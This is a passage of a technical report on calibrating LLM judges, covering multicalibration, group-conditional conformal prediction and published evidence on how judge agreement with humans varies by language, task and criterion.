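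Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced *multicalibration* for algorithms that predict probabilities about people, such as the chance that a borrower will repay a loan. They worried that an algorithm might give everyone in a poor community the same low probability. This may be correct on average, but it hurts the members who would repay, even if the data could have identified them. Multicalibration therefore requires calibration in every group that a rule from some chosen family can pick out, however much the groups overlap.

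For a judge, let c(x) be the confidence score and p(x) the probability that the verdict on case x matches the human label. The score is calibrated on a group g with tolerance t if, after setting aside at most a share t of the group's cases,

|E[c(x) − p(x) | x in g, c(x) = v]| ≤ t for every score v

It is multicalibrated if this holds for every group on a list that the user chose in advance.

Suppose a judge agrees with people on 95% of English coding questions and 65% of Hindi ones, and the two are equally common. A score of 0.80 on every coding question is calibrated for coding as a whole but not for either language. If the guarantee must also cover English and Hindi coding questions as separate groups, the two groups need different scores.

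*Multiaccuracy* is a weaker requirement that the average score match the average agreement rate in each group. An example from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, which applies directly to AI judges, shows why this is too weak. Suppose the judge is right half the time on every case in a group, and the score is 1 on half of the cases and 0 on the rest. The average score is correct at 0.5, but the judge accepts the cases that score 1, and its verdicts on them are wrong half the time.

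### Patching the score

The algorithm that produces a multicalibrated score starts with an initial score for each case. This can be 0.5 for every case or an existing confidence score, rounded to a grid of levels.

1. For each group and each level, compare the average score with the share of verdicts that match the human labels. Skip levels that hold too few of the group's cases.
2. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, add the difference to the score of every case at that level in that group, keeping scores between 0 and 1.
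3. Repeat until no group has a level with too large a gap.

In an invented example, a run has 1,000 labelled cases, a tolerance of five points and a minimum of 40 cases per level. The judge gave 60 Hindi questions a score of 0.90 and agreed with people on 45 of them. Twenty-five of the 60 are coding questions, and the judge agreed with people on 22 of those. Another 20 coding questions, none in Hindi, already have a score of 0.75, and the judge agreed with people on 15 of them.

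| Step | Group and score | Cases | Agreements | Agreement rate | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hindi, 0.90 | 60 | 45 | 75% | Lower all 60 scores to 0.75 |
| 2 | Coding, 0.75 | 45 | 37 | 82% | Raise all 45 scores to 0.82 |
| 3 | Hindi, 0.75 | 35 | 23 | 66% | None, because there are fewer than 40 cases |

The first patch moves 25 Hindi coding questions to 0.75, joining the 20 coding questions already there. That level now looks too low for coding, so the second patch raises those questions. The Hindi coding questions have gone from 0.90 to 0.75 to 0.82, and their observed rate is 88%. Without them, the other 35 Hindi questions are nine points overconfident, but they are exempt because the group is smaller than the minimum size.

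Before the first patch, a judge with a threshold of 0.85 would have accepted all 60 Hindi questions, with 25% disagreement. After the patch, it abstains on them.

### Why the patching stops

Since a patch for one group can spoil the calibration of another, the procedure might seem able to go round in circles. Squared error rules this out. Write A = 1 for a case where the verdict matches the human label and A = 0 otherwise, and add up (c − A)² over all the labelled cases. For the 60 Hindi questions, the sum before the first patch is

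45 × (0.90 − 1)² + 15 × (0.90 − 0)² = 0.45 + 12.15 = 12.60

and after it

45 × (0.75 − 1)² + 15 × (0.75 − 0)² = 2.81 + 8.44 = 11.25

The total has dropped by 1.35, which is 60 × 0.15². Shifting n cases by their average gap Δ lowers the total by nΔ², whatever the shift does to other groups. Every patch covers at least 40 cases with a gap of at least 0.05, so it lowers the total by at least 0.10. The total can't go below zero, so if it starts at 130, or 0.13 per case, there can be at most 1,300 patches.

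The proof in Hébert-Johnson and colleagues is the same, except that it uses the squared distance between the scores and the true probabilities p(x). The maximum number of patches is proportional to 1/(t³wγ), where w is the width of a level and γ is the smallest group's share of all cases.

Multicalibration doesn't have to make the scores less accurate, since every patch lowers squared error. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, for any reference collection of scores, some multicalibrated score has an average squared error at most 6t above that of the best score in the collection. The collection can be a single existing score. Many fairness criteria, such as equal error rates across groups, can require less accurate predictions. Multicalibration can still lower the judge's acceptance rate, as it did for the 60 Hindi questions, but only where the score had been too high.

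The argument so far covers only the labelled cases, and the patches may not hold on new ones. An agreement rate of 75% on 60 cases is 15 points below the score, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. The second patch is based on 37 agreements out of 45 where about 34 were expected, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The procedure also searches hundreds of pairs of group and level for gaps, so it will find some that exist only in the calibration sample. Its later comparisons depend on the earlier patches, so the usual correction for a fixed number of tests does not apply.

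Hébert-Johnson and colleagues handle this with *differential privacy*, a technique that adds random noise to answers so that they reveal little about any one data point. The algorithm submits its current average score for a group and level. If that score is close to the observed rate, the algorithm learns only that it is close. Otherwise, it receives a noisy estimate of the rate. Because the algorithm learns so little about individual cases, it can't fit them closely, so the calibration also holds for new cases. A user with an ordinary labelling budget can more simply keep some labels out of the patching and run the joint test of all the groups on those.

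### What a multicalibrated score promises for accepted judgments

With perfect calibration inside a group, disagreement among the group's accepted cases is at most 1 − λ at threshold λ. With tolerance t there are two corrections. At each score level, the agreement rate can be up to t lower than the score. The cases set aside, at most a share t of the group, can all be disagreements. If the judge accepts a share a of the group, those cases make up at most t/a of the accepted ones, so the group's disagreement rate d satisfies

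d ≤ 1 − λ + t + t/a

With λ = 0.90 and t = 0.02, the limit is 16% if the judge accepts half of the group's cases and 32% if it accepts only a tenth. To guarantee a limit of 10% when the judge accepts half, the user would need to raise the threshold λ to 0.96.

The size of the group doesn't appear in this formula, which seems too good to be true. It comes back through the number of labels. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues need a number proportional to

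log(number of groups) / (t^5.5 γ^1.5)

Halving the tolerance multiplies this by 45, and halving the smallest group's share multiplies it by 2.8. Even without the logarithm and the constant, t = 0.05 and γ = 0.05 give more than a billion. The definition is demanding partly because, with levels 0.05 wide and a tolerance of 0.05, the algorithm may skip a level only if it holds less than 0.25% of the group. The invented run had a minimum of 40 cases, and a Hindi group would need 16,000 labels before a level with 0.25% of them held 40.

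Newer work measures the error differently, as a total over all traffic. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) defines it as

max over groups g of Σ_v |E[1{x in g, c(x) = v} · (v − A)]|

If this is at most ε, a similar calculation gives

d ≤ 1 − λ + ε/m

where m is the share of all cases that are in the group and that the judge accepts. Now the size of the group matters openly. The table uses λ = 0.95, ε = 0.005 and an acceptance rate of 60% in every group.

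| Group's share of all cases | m | Limit on the group's disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.30 | 6.7% |
| 20% | 0.12 | 9.2% |
| 5% | 0.03 | 21.7% |
| 1% | 0.006 | 88.3% |

The marginal guarantee's limit of α/w has the same form. But α is the user's target, while more labels can reduce the error ε, so multicalibration can protect a 5% group if the user has enough labels.

### How the cost grows

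For calibration over all traffic, the number of labels needed to reach error ε grows as 1/ε². This is the same rate as for estimating one average, because a constant score equal to the judge's overall agreement rate is calibrated. (Such a score is useless for abstention, since the judge must accept everything or nothing.) *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proves that the number of labels needed for multicalibration grows as 1/ε³, up to logarithmic factors, and that no method can do better in the worst case. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many labels, instead of four.

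Earlier methods need many more samples, about 1/ε⁷ for the 2017 algorithm and 1/ε⁴ for several later ones when converted to the same measure. The best previous lower bound was 1/ε^2.5, and it applied only to scores with no randomness. The new lower bound holds even for a simple problem with few groups and a true probability that rises steadily along a line, so the difficulty doesn't depend on strange data. A given judge may still be easier to calibrate than the worst case. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) extends the analysis to quantities with several levels, where the exponent rises to 4 for two levels and 5 for three. The exponent stays at 3 for agreement, which is a plain average.

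The methods that reach 1/ε³ randomize the score by drawing the confidence for each case from a distribution. The same question could therefore clear the threshold on one run and miss it on another, which may be unacceptable to a user who has to explain the judge's decisions.

The number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. With 100 yes-or-no attributes, there are about 63 million groups that combine four of them, and the logarithm of 63 million is about five times that of 27. Computing time is the obstacle, since the basic algorithm checks every group in every round. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that this can't be avoided in general, because finding a badly calibrated group is as hard as *agnostic learning*, the task of finding a useful rule in a family when no rule in it fits the data perfectly. That task is easier for some families.

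Rare groups need many more labels. For a group ten times rarer, ε must be ten times smaller to keep the extra term ε/m fixed, and because the number of labels grows as 1/ε³, that takes about 1,000 times as many. Mondrian calibration needs the same number of labels from the group however rare it is, so about ten times as many in total if the user labels cases at random. For a fixed list of K groups, another option is to give every cell of the partition its own average. This takes about 2^K/ε² labels, which can be fewer than 1/ε³ when K is small.

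Multicalibration provides more than an abstaining judge with one threshold needs. Its definition adds up the errors at every score, including those far below the threshold, where the judge gives no verdicts. A disagreement bound depends only on the overall error above the threshold, which is one number per group. Patching is therefore probably better for improving the score than as the certificate itself. The joint test on fresh labels can supply the certificate, and its validity doesn't depend on how well the patching worked.

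### Prediction sets for overlapping groups

The same ideas have a parallel history in conformal prediction, where the goal is set coverage. Instead of setting one threshold on the score for how badly a label fits, Jung, Noarov and colleagues give each case its own threshold, made up of a starting value and one adjustment for each group the case belongs to:

q(x) = q₀(x) + Σ β_g, summed over the groups g that contain x

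If Hindi adds 0.05 and coding adds 0.10, a Hindi coding question gets 0.15. There are 27 adjustments to fit instead of 1,152 thresholds.

Their first algorithm, BatchGCP, chooses the adjustments by *quantile regression*, which minimizes the pinball loss. A calibration case with score s and threshold q contributes (1 − α)(s − q) to the loss if s is above q and α(q − s) otherwise. Raising a group's adjustment increases the loss at a rate of α for each case in the group that the sets already cover, and decreases it at a rate of 1 − α for each case they miss. At the minimum, the total rates of increase and decrease are equal. With α = 0.10 and 200 cases in a group, this happens when the sets cover 180 and miss 20, since 0.10 × 180 = 0.90 × 20 = 18. The same condition holds for each group's adjustment separately, so coverage is 90% in every group, whether or not the groups overlap.

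Coverage can be below 90% where two groups overlap, even if it is 90% in each group. Suppose Hindi coding questions make up a fifth of the Hindi group and a fifth of the coding group. If coverage is 60% on those questions and 97.5% on the rest of each group, both groups have exactly 90%. A user who cares about the intersection has to list it as a separate group.

The second algorithm, BatchMVP, adds a condition. Coverage must also be 90% among the cases in a group that received the same threshold. Without this, a method could return every label 90% of the time and no label otherwise, and have perfect coverage in every group. BatchMVP is the patching algorithm again. It looks for a group and a threshold value where coverage is wrong, shifts the threshold for those cases, and repeats, with pinball loss in place of squared error. If η is the tolerance, the coverage error for a group g and threshold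 value v is at most

√η / √P(x in g, q(x) = v)

With η = 0.0004, this allows a 10-point error on a pair that makes up 4% of all cases and a 20-point error on a pair that makes up 1%.

In the simulated test, ten yes-or-no features defined 20 overlapping groups, and calibration used 15,000 labels. Over 50 runs, BatchGCP's coverage was almost exactly 90% in every group, and BatchMVP's was within about one percentage point of that. BatchMVP needed 46 rounds on average. On Californian incomes, with groups for race and sex, BatchMVP needed 11 rounds. Both methods' coverage was again close to the target, while a single threshold fell short in some groups.

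The theoretical guarantees are much weaker than the experimental results. The theorem that limits BatchMVP's running time on sampled data requires at least about nine quintillion labels for η = 0.01, 20 groups and the most favourable score distribution. Jung, Noarov and colleagues acknowledge the large constant and suggest using the observed number of rounds in a companion bound instead. The experiments are good evidence that the method works with 15,000 labels, but they don't show whether it works for a judge with 500.

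### A finite-sample version, and a faster one

With few labels, BatchGCP's adjustments fit the calibration cases better than they fit new ones. In *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) ran plain quantile regression on simulated data and found noticeable undercoverage when there was one adjustable parameter for every 10 or 20 labels. A platform with 27 groups and 500 labels would be in that range.

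Their method puts the new case into the fit. For each candidate label y, it adds the new case to the calibration data as if y were its true label, refits all the adjustments, and keeps y if its score is at or below the threshold that the new fit gives the case. When y is the true label, the new case has played exactly the same part as every calibration case. The balance argument guarantees coverage across all n + 1 cases, and the new one is equally likely to be any of them. For every group G on the list,

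P(the set contains the true label | x in G) ≥ 1 − α

This holds at any sample size and for any overlap between groups. If the scores have no ties, coverage is also at most 1 − α + K/((n + 1)·P(G)), where K is the number of groups. With 27 groups, 500 labels and a group that makes up 5% of cases, this upper bound is above 100%, so it doesn't rule out sets that contain every label. Mondrian calibration also produces such sets in a small group.

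The guarantee also holds when the mix of groups changes. Coverage is still at least 1 − α if the new traffic is a reweighting of the old in which each case's weight is the sum of non-negative weights for the listed groups it belongs to. The method doesn't need an estimate of the new mix. Like the Mondrian guarantee for sets, this one holds on average over calibration sets and has no δ. Gibbs and colleagues find in simulations that coverage varies little from one calibration set to the next, but they don't prove it. The method also has to solve a regression for each new case, though they give an efficient algorithm.

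Bairaktari, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*, return to a single regression for all cases. They named the method after Wassily Kandinsky, whose circles overlap, in contrast with Mondrian's rectangles. It allows two kinds of group that the others don't. A group may depend on the true label, so "cases where people preferred the shorter answer" is allowed. Membership may also be a probability, which is useful when the user doesn't observe the group at deployment and has to guess it, as with a domain tag from an imperfect classifier. (Bao and colleagues also handle attributes that are known only at calibration time.)

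With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set, the coverage error in a group with share π of all cases is at most

(1/π) · [C√(K/n) + K/n + max(α, 1 − α)·√(2 ln(4/δ)/n)]

where C is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. The error shrinks as 1/√n, while the earlier analysis of BatchGCP gave only the fourth root of n. For small groups it's still a loose bound. With 10,000 labels, α = δ = 0.10 and a 5% group, the last term alone allows an error of 49 points. The group has about 500 labels of its own, and separate calibration on those would usually put coverage within three points of the target.

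Bairaktari and colleagues tested the Kandinsky method with DistilBERT, a small language model, trained to detect toxic comments on online articles. This is one of the datasets on which Jones and colleagues saw abstention widen the gaps between groups. The test used sixteen overlapping groups, each defined by one of eight demographic attributes a comment might mention and by whether the comment was toxic. Over 100 random splits, the Kandinsky method had the smallest average coverage error across groups once there were more than 500 calibration labels per group on average. At 250 per group, separate thresholds for toxic and non-toxic comments did better, though they didn't improve with more labels. When the average was 4,000 labels per group, the Kandinsky method did best in groups that had more than 2,000. Detecting toxic comments is much like judging whether an answer is acceptable, but few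 users calibrate a judge with thousands of labels per group.

A second test used incomes in 31 US states, with 4,000 calibration labels per state. The method estimated each person's state from other information and had the smallest gap between the best- and worst-covered states, but the gap widened for every method as the number of states grew.

### Coverage in a group is not agreement in a group

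These methods share the weakness of CS-WCP: all the permitted misses can fall on the cases that get a verdict. If those are a share a of a group's cases, the only limit on the group's disagreement rate is

d ≤ α/a

If an empty set counts as a wrong verdict, a group with 90% coverage and a 40% acceptance rate can have accepted verdicts that are wrong 25% of the time. The problem is worst in groups the judge finds hard, because those have the lowest acceptance rates. BatchMVP's extra condition doesn't remove it, because cases with the same threshold can still have sets of different sizes, and coverage is only correct on average over them.

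Aiming for higher coverage, such as 96% for a group with a 40% acceptance rate, makes the sets larger, so the acceptance rate falls and the target has to rise again. The joint test at one threshold and multicalibration avoid this problem because they work directly on the accepted cases. The joint test is for a list of groups that each have enough labels, while multicalibration controls the error at each score.

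### Why no method can cover every single case

The strictest extension of guarantees over overlapping groups would be a guarantee for each individual question. Gibbs and colleagues list three things a user would like from a prediction set: no assumptions about the data, validity with a finite number of labels, and the right coverage for every case. Vovk's 2012 paper on conditional validity, work by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, and work by Barber and colleagues showed that no useful method has all three. According to Bao and colleagues, exact coverage for each case is possible only with trivial sets whose expected size is infinite.

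The case of an abstaining judge shows why. Suppose the promise is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set, no accepted case has more than a 10% chance of disagreement, whatever the data are like. Suppose also that questions about one obscure tax rule make up one in a million cases. A calibration set of 500 labels contains none of them about 99.95% of the time. If the judge is always wrong about the tax rule, the promise requires it to abstain on these questions in at least 1 − δ of calibration sets. But a calibration set without these questions is the same whether the judge is always right or always wrong about them, so the calibration rule must make the judge abstain almost as often when it is always right.

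The same argument applies to every tiny region, and if nearly every question is new, every case belongs to a tiny region. With δ = 0.10, the judge can therefore accept at most about 10% of cases on average, even if it never makes a mistake. A rule that ignored the labels and accepted everything with probability 10%, and nothing otherwise, would accept as many cases on average.

If the user assumes that the judge behaves similarly on similar questions, labels for other tax questions provide evidence about the one being judged. The guarantee then depends on that assumption, and 500 labels are too few to check it for every kind of question.

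Gibbs and colleagues describe the ground between the two extremes using weights. Coverage is right for every case exactly when

E[f(x) · (1{y in the set} − (1 − α))] = 0

for every weighting f of the cases. If f can only be constant, this is the marginal guarantee. If f can be any combination of group indicators, it is the guarantee for overlapping groups. Between those and all possible weightings there are smoother families, such as bell-shaped weights centred on any chosen kind of case. Exact coverage for a family that rich is impossible too, but their method estimates how far coverage will fall short or overshoot for each weighting. In a simulated example the estimates closely matched the coverage that the sets actually had.

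## How much judges' agreement with humans differs by domain, task and language

If a judge agrees with people about equally often in every group, one guarantee for all judgments is enough. In published measurements, a strong judge's agreement varies by only a few points across major languages, but it can vary by 20 points or more between types of task or between easy and hard cases. Most of these figures describe every case given to the judge, while a guarantee covers only accepted judgments, where the gaps may be larger or smaller.

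### The same questions in 23 languages

*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) gives the cleanest comparison of languages because it uses the same cases in each one. The cases come from RewardBench, an English benchmark of prompts that each have a preferred and a rejected answer. Gureja and colleagues translated them into 23 languages with Google Translate, dropped prompts that translated badly, and kept the English preferences as labels. Each language has about 2,870 cases: 1,430 on reasoning, 736 on safety and 703 on chat. A model's score is the share of pairs on which it picks the preferred answer.

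They tested LLM judges and also *reward models*, which output a number for each answer instead of a written verdict.

| Model | Type | Average | Lowest language | Highest language | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | LLM judge | 83.5% | Persian, 81.9% | French, 85.2% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | LLM judge | 81.1% | Korean, 79.2% | French and Portuguese, 82.9% | 3.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | LLM judge | 76.6% | Korean, 74.3% | Dutch and Portuguese, 77.8% | 3.5 |
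| Aya Expanse 32B | LLM judge | 71.9% | Korean, 67.9% | Ukrainian, 73.9% | 6.0 |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Reward model | 76.2% | Hebrew, 64.0% | Spanish, 79.8% | 15.8 |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | Reward model | 68.1% | Persian, 57.5% | German, 73.6% | 16.1 |

Chance could explain much of the spread in the first three rows. With 2,870 cases and a true rate of 83.5%, a score is typically off by about 0.7 points. If the 23 scores were independent, a judge that was equally good in every language would still have a gap of more than 2.5 points, on average, between its highest and lowest scores. The languages share their cases, so the effect of chance is probably smaller, but any real difference within a 3.3-point spread would still be small. The 16-point spreads of the two reward models are far too large to be chance.

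The language gap also depends on the task. On average, the ten best models scored 6.2 points lower in the other languages than in English on ordinary chat, but only 2.3 points lower on reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo scored 3.6 points lower on the harder chat cases and 0.8 points higher on reasoning. A user who certifies a judge for each language as a whole could therefore miss a shortfall in, say, Korean chat.

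All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them. The 23 languages are all major ones, so the small spreads can't be assumed to hold for Yorùbá or Telugu.

### A weaker judge or weaker labels

A low score in one language can come from the judge, the translation or the human labels. When Gureja and colleagues replaced Google Translate with a weaker system, scores fell by 1 to 3 points, which is most of the spread in GPT-4 Turbo's scores across languages.

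They also asked native speakers of three languages to label a sample of the translated cases. After corrections, the speakers matched the carried-over label on 98.0% of cases in Spanish, 95.3% in Indonesian and 94.2% in Hindi. Suppose a judge picks the truly better answer at rate a, and the label is wrong at rate h, independently of the judge. For a choice between two answers, the measured agreement is

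a(1 − h) + (1 − a)h

With a = 0.90, this gives 88.4% at the Spanish rate of mismatches and 85.4% at the Hindi rate. The judge is equally good in both languages, but its score differs by three points. (The calculation treats every mismatch as a wrong label, which overstates the problem, because Gureja and colleagues traced most mismatches to mistakes by the annotators.)

The number of annotators matters even more. If each annotator picks the better answer 85% of the time, a majority of three independent annotators picks it 94% of the time. The same judge would agree with the majority on 85% of cases and with a single annotator on only 78%. A platform with three annotators per case in English and one in Finnish would measure a seven-point gap between the languages even if the judge were equally accurate in both.

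The guarantee covers agreement with the annotators' labels, so the Finnish group would get a stricter threshold, or none, because of its annotators. Having more annotators per case would fix this, while a better judge would help much less.

### Chance-corrected agreement

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, reached a much bleaker conclusion about languages. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B, all now superseded, on parallel data in 25 languages. Depending on the task, each language had between 142 and 1,191 cases. They report an average *Fleiss' kappa* of about 0.3, where 1 would be perfect agreement. (The 25 values in their table for correct-or-incorrect verdicts average 0.24.)

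Their kappa measures how well the judge's verdicts in different languages agree with one another, treating each language as a separate rater. It does not compare the judge with people. All the answers were the datasets' own reference answers, so the right verdict was always "correct", and their accuracy figure is the share of answers that the judge marked correct.

Kappa also corrects for chance. If P is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ the rate that chance alone would produce, then

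κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

When a judge marks nearly everything correct, its verdicts in two languages will agree on nearly every case by chance. This chance agreement, Pₑ, is then close to 1, and a few disagreements are enough to make kappa small. For two possible verdicts, Pₑ is p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share marked correct, so we can calculate the raw agreement from p and each published kappa.

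| Judge and task | Marked correct | Kappa | Raw agreement between two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, question answering | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, translation | 92.4% | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |

The judge with the highest kappa has the lowest raw agreement. Agreement guarantees use raw agreement, so a judge with a kappa of 0.3 could still meet a 10% disagreement target in every language. Low kappas are still informative. GPT-3.5 rejected about 2% of the correct answers, but which ones it rejected depended heavily on the language. Fu and Liu also compared each language with English, and found kappas of 0.30 to 0.61 for Spanish and German on question answering, but as low as 0.002 for Telugu on maths problems.

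*When Languages Disagree* (2026) reports both accuracy and kappa on six datasets, and shows that a judge can be more consistent across languages on a dataset where it is less accurate. Its base judge was most consistent on MMLU-ProX, a set of hard exam questions, with a kappa of 0.55, but it answered only 56.2% of them correctly. On XStoryCloze, where the task is to choose the right ending for a story, it was correct 74.5% of the time with a kappa of 0.24.

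### Where nobody has checked

There is little evidence on less common languages because few researchers collect human labels in them. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveys papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing research, up to November 2025. Of 650 papers that mention LLM judges, 33 use them as evaluators in multilingual or low-resource settings. Twenty-three of the 33 compare the judge with human or reference labels, some of them only in English. One of these built a judge of dialogue coherence for five languages and checked it against people on an English benchmark.

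Eight papers report no check against human or reference labels, and three of those use AI judges on text in low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yorùbá. GPT models served as judges in 26 of the 33 papers, which means much of this evidence also comes from superseded models.

According to the survey, Watts and colleagues found that judges agreed less with people when the judge scored answers directly, particularly in Bengali and Odia. Hada and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to give higher scores in cases where people disagreed, most strongly in lower-resource languages and non-Latin scripts. This is a concern when a single threshold is used for all languages, because a judge that scores too generously may also be confident in those scores.

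### An aggregate pass that hid a weak subset

Gaps between types of task can be much larger. The clearest recent example is *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether judges prefer one of two identical answers and whether they pick the better answer when there is one. "Dark current" refers to the preference between identical answers, by analogy with the signal that flows in a light sensor when no light falls on it.

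Their largest test used 485 pairs from RewardBench 2, a 2026 benchmark with six subsets, and one judge, a compressed version of Qwen3.5-35B run locally. A neutral prompt asked for the better answer, and a strict prompt told the judge to choose only when one answer had a material advantage. The judge compared each pair in both orders, for 970 calls per prompt, and could declare a tie. A call counted as a match if the judge picked the benchmark's preferred answer, and a tie counted as a miss.

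The judge never preferred one of two identical answers, and with both prompts it passed the 75% threshold for picking the better answer. It did far worse on one subset, Precise Instruction Following (Precise IF).

| | Pairs | Calls | Matches, neutral prompt | Matches, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subsets | 485 | 970 | 836 (86.2%) | 773 (79.7%) |
| Precise IF | 77 | 154 | 91 (59.1%) | 58 (37.7%) |
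| The other five subsets | 408 | 816 | 745 (91.3%) | 715 (87.6%) |

Precise IF made up only 16% of the calls, so it had little effect on the average. If the judge had missed all of those calls under the neutral prompt, the overall rate would still have been 76.8%.

Usami and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the subsets and call these figures descriptive. The two orders of a pair are not independent, so the safest count is 77 cases, not 154. On that basis, a rough 95% interval is 27% to 49% for the strict prompt and 48% to 70% for the neutral one. Both intervals are wide, but neither comes near the rate on the other subsets. The study used the benchmark's own labels without checking them against human preferences, so the labels could explain some of the gap.

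The cause of the weakness is unclear. The strict prompt told the judge to treat small differences in style or wording as ties, and a broken formatting instruction may look like such a difference. That would not explain the 59% under the neutral prompt. Another judge, gpt-oss-120b, showed the same pattern more mildly in a smaller test of 102 pairs. Under the neutral prompt, it preferred one of two identical answers only twice, both times in Precise IF.

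Judges can be more accurate on tasks with checkable answers. Usami and colleagues also built 96 small programming tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one, and confirmed the labels by running the programs on every allowed input. Under the neutral prompt, gpt-oss-120b scored 100% on these tasks and 89.2% on the 102 benchmark pairs, while Qwen3.8-flash-next scored 96.4% and 90.7%. The prompts changed along with the tasks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the domain.

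Older or less direct evidence shows task gaps of similar size. GPT-4o accepted 92.0% of Fu and Liu's reference answers to reading questions but 65.6% of the reference summaries, although reference summaries are not always good. The base judge's accuracy in *When Languages Disagree* ranged from 49.0% to 74.5% across six datasets.

### The criterion matters more than the judge

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, compared the effect of using a better judge with the effect of such differences. They used 240 summaries, from eight systems on 30 articles, in SummEval, a collection of news summaries that human annotators rated from 1 to 5 for coherence, relevance, fluency and consistency with the article. The human label was the average of three annotators' ratings, rounded to a whole number. Four judges, all since superseded, rated the summaries on the same scale.

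One study used conformal prediction to put a set of plausible ratings around each of the judge's ratings, so that the set contains the human rating at least 90% of the time. The method finds the smallest distance q such that the judge's rating is within q of the human's in 90% of the calibration cases. Each set then contains every rating within q of the judge's, so a judge whose ratings are close to the human ratings gets small sets.

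| Average set size (out of 5) | Relevance | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.17 | 4.51 | 4.76 | 4.99 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.82 | 3.04 | 4.97 | 4.93 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.99 | 3.62 | 4.48 | 4.76 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 3.06 | 4.47 | 4.98 | 4.99 |

Set size varies much more between criteria than between judges. Averaged over judges, it ranges from 3.0 for relevance to 4.9 for fluency. The judges' averages over criteria range only from 3.9 to 4.4. In a standard variance decomposition, the criterion accounts for about 84% of the variation among the 16 judge-criterion averages and the judge for about 6%.

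The whole-number scale exaggerates the differences, because q can only move in whole steps. If q has to rise from 1 to 2 to cover the last few calibration cases, the set for a summary rated 3 grows from three ratings to all five. Several fluency and consistency cells have set coverage of 99% or more, far above the 90% target, which is a sign of such a jump.

Gupta and Kumar also propose using set size as a warning for individual summaries. Across 1,918 ratings from all judges and criteria, set size had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the distance between the judge's and the human's ratings. Within a single criterion, the correlation was 0.34 for consistency, about 0.15 for coherence and fluency, and zero for relevance. Most of the pooled correlation therefore reflects differences between criteria. This follows from the method, because q is fixed for each judge and criterion, and the set size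 then depends only on the rating the judge gave.

Which criterion looks hard depends on the method. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, also used SummEval, with all 1,600 summaries and the unrounded average of the same three annotators' scores. With GPT-4o mini as the judge and a 90% target, one of their standard methods gave average intervals 1.15 points wide for consistency, 1.44 for fluency, 2.09 for relevance and 2.87 for coherence. All seven interval methods they tried gave this order. Consistency and fluency have the narrowest intervals here, but they had the widest sets in Gupta and Kumar's study with the same judge.

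The likely explanation is that the two studies measure distance from different starting points. Gupta and Kumar measure from the judge's own rating, so a judge that is consistently two points harsher than people gets wide sets. Sheng and colleagues use the calibration labels to learn which human rating goes with each pattern of the judge's probabilities, which removes a constant offset. Gupta and Kumar also note that nearly all the SummEval summaries are fluent. If people almost always give high marks, their ratings are easy to predict, and the judge may contribute little.

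Both studies find that the criterion matters more than the judge. When Sheng and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with a version of DeepSeek-R1, the interval for each criterion changed by at most 0.2 points, while the criteria differed by more than 1.5. On four reasoning datasets with about 200 cases each, the same method produced intervals 3.0 to 3.8 points wide on a scale that spans 4 points. Small calibration sets and a different prompt may explain part of that width.

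### Moving a confidence correction between domains

The same confidence score can mean different things in different domains, even when the judge ranks answers well in each. A correction to the judge's confidence scores in one domain may therefore not work in another, even if the share of correct answers is similar in both.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested this idea. Their judges, mainly eight small open models, stated the probability that an answer was correct for 40 answers in each of eight English domains, including maths, reading comprehension, dialogue summaries and code. Automatic rules, rather than human annotators, decided which answers were correct. For each of the eight main judges and every ordered pair of domains, they fitted a correction on 24 answers from one domain and tested it on 24 from the other, for 448 transfers in total.

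They scored the results with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer was correct, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and a judge that always gives a probability of 50% scores 0.25.

| Correction | Average Brier score | Transfers it made worse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | – |
| Platt scaling (two parameters), fitted on one other domain | 0.362 | 34% |
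| Temperature scaling (one parameter), fitted on one other domain | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on all other domains | 0.251 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on 16 answers from the domain itself | 0.243 | 9% |

The uncorrected scores are worse than always predicting 50%, which means the judges were badly overconfident. Even the best correction is barely better than always predicting 50%. It probably helps mainly by pulling extreme probabilities towards the middle, which most domains needed.

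The difference between two domains in the share of correct answers poorly predicted whether Platt scaling would transfer. Its correlation with the change in Brier score was 0.25, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and it fell to 0.09 when a second model wrote the answers. An example based on the paper's proof shows why. Suppose a judge gives half the answers a 0.25 probability of being correct and the other half 0.75. In one domain, 25% of the first group and 75% of the second are correct, so the scores are perfectly calibrated. In the other domain, the rates are reversed. Half of all answers are correct in both domains, so the difference is zero, but every score in the second domain is off by 50 percentage points.

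Afrin and Shihab also derived a certificate that can prove a transfer has failed. It never raised a false alarm in their simulations, but with 1,024 labels from each domain it caught only 13% of the bad transfers.

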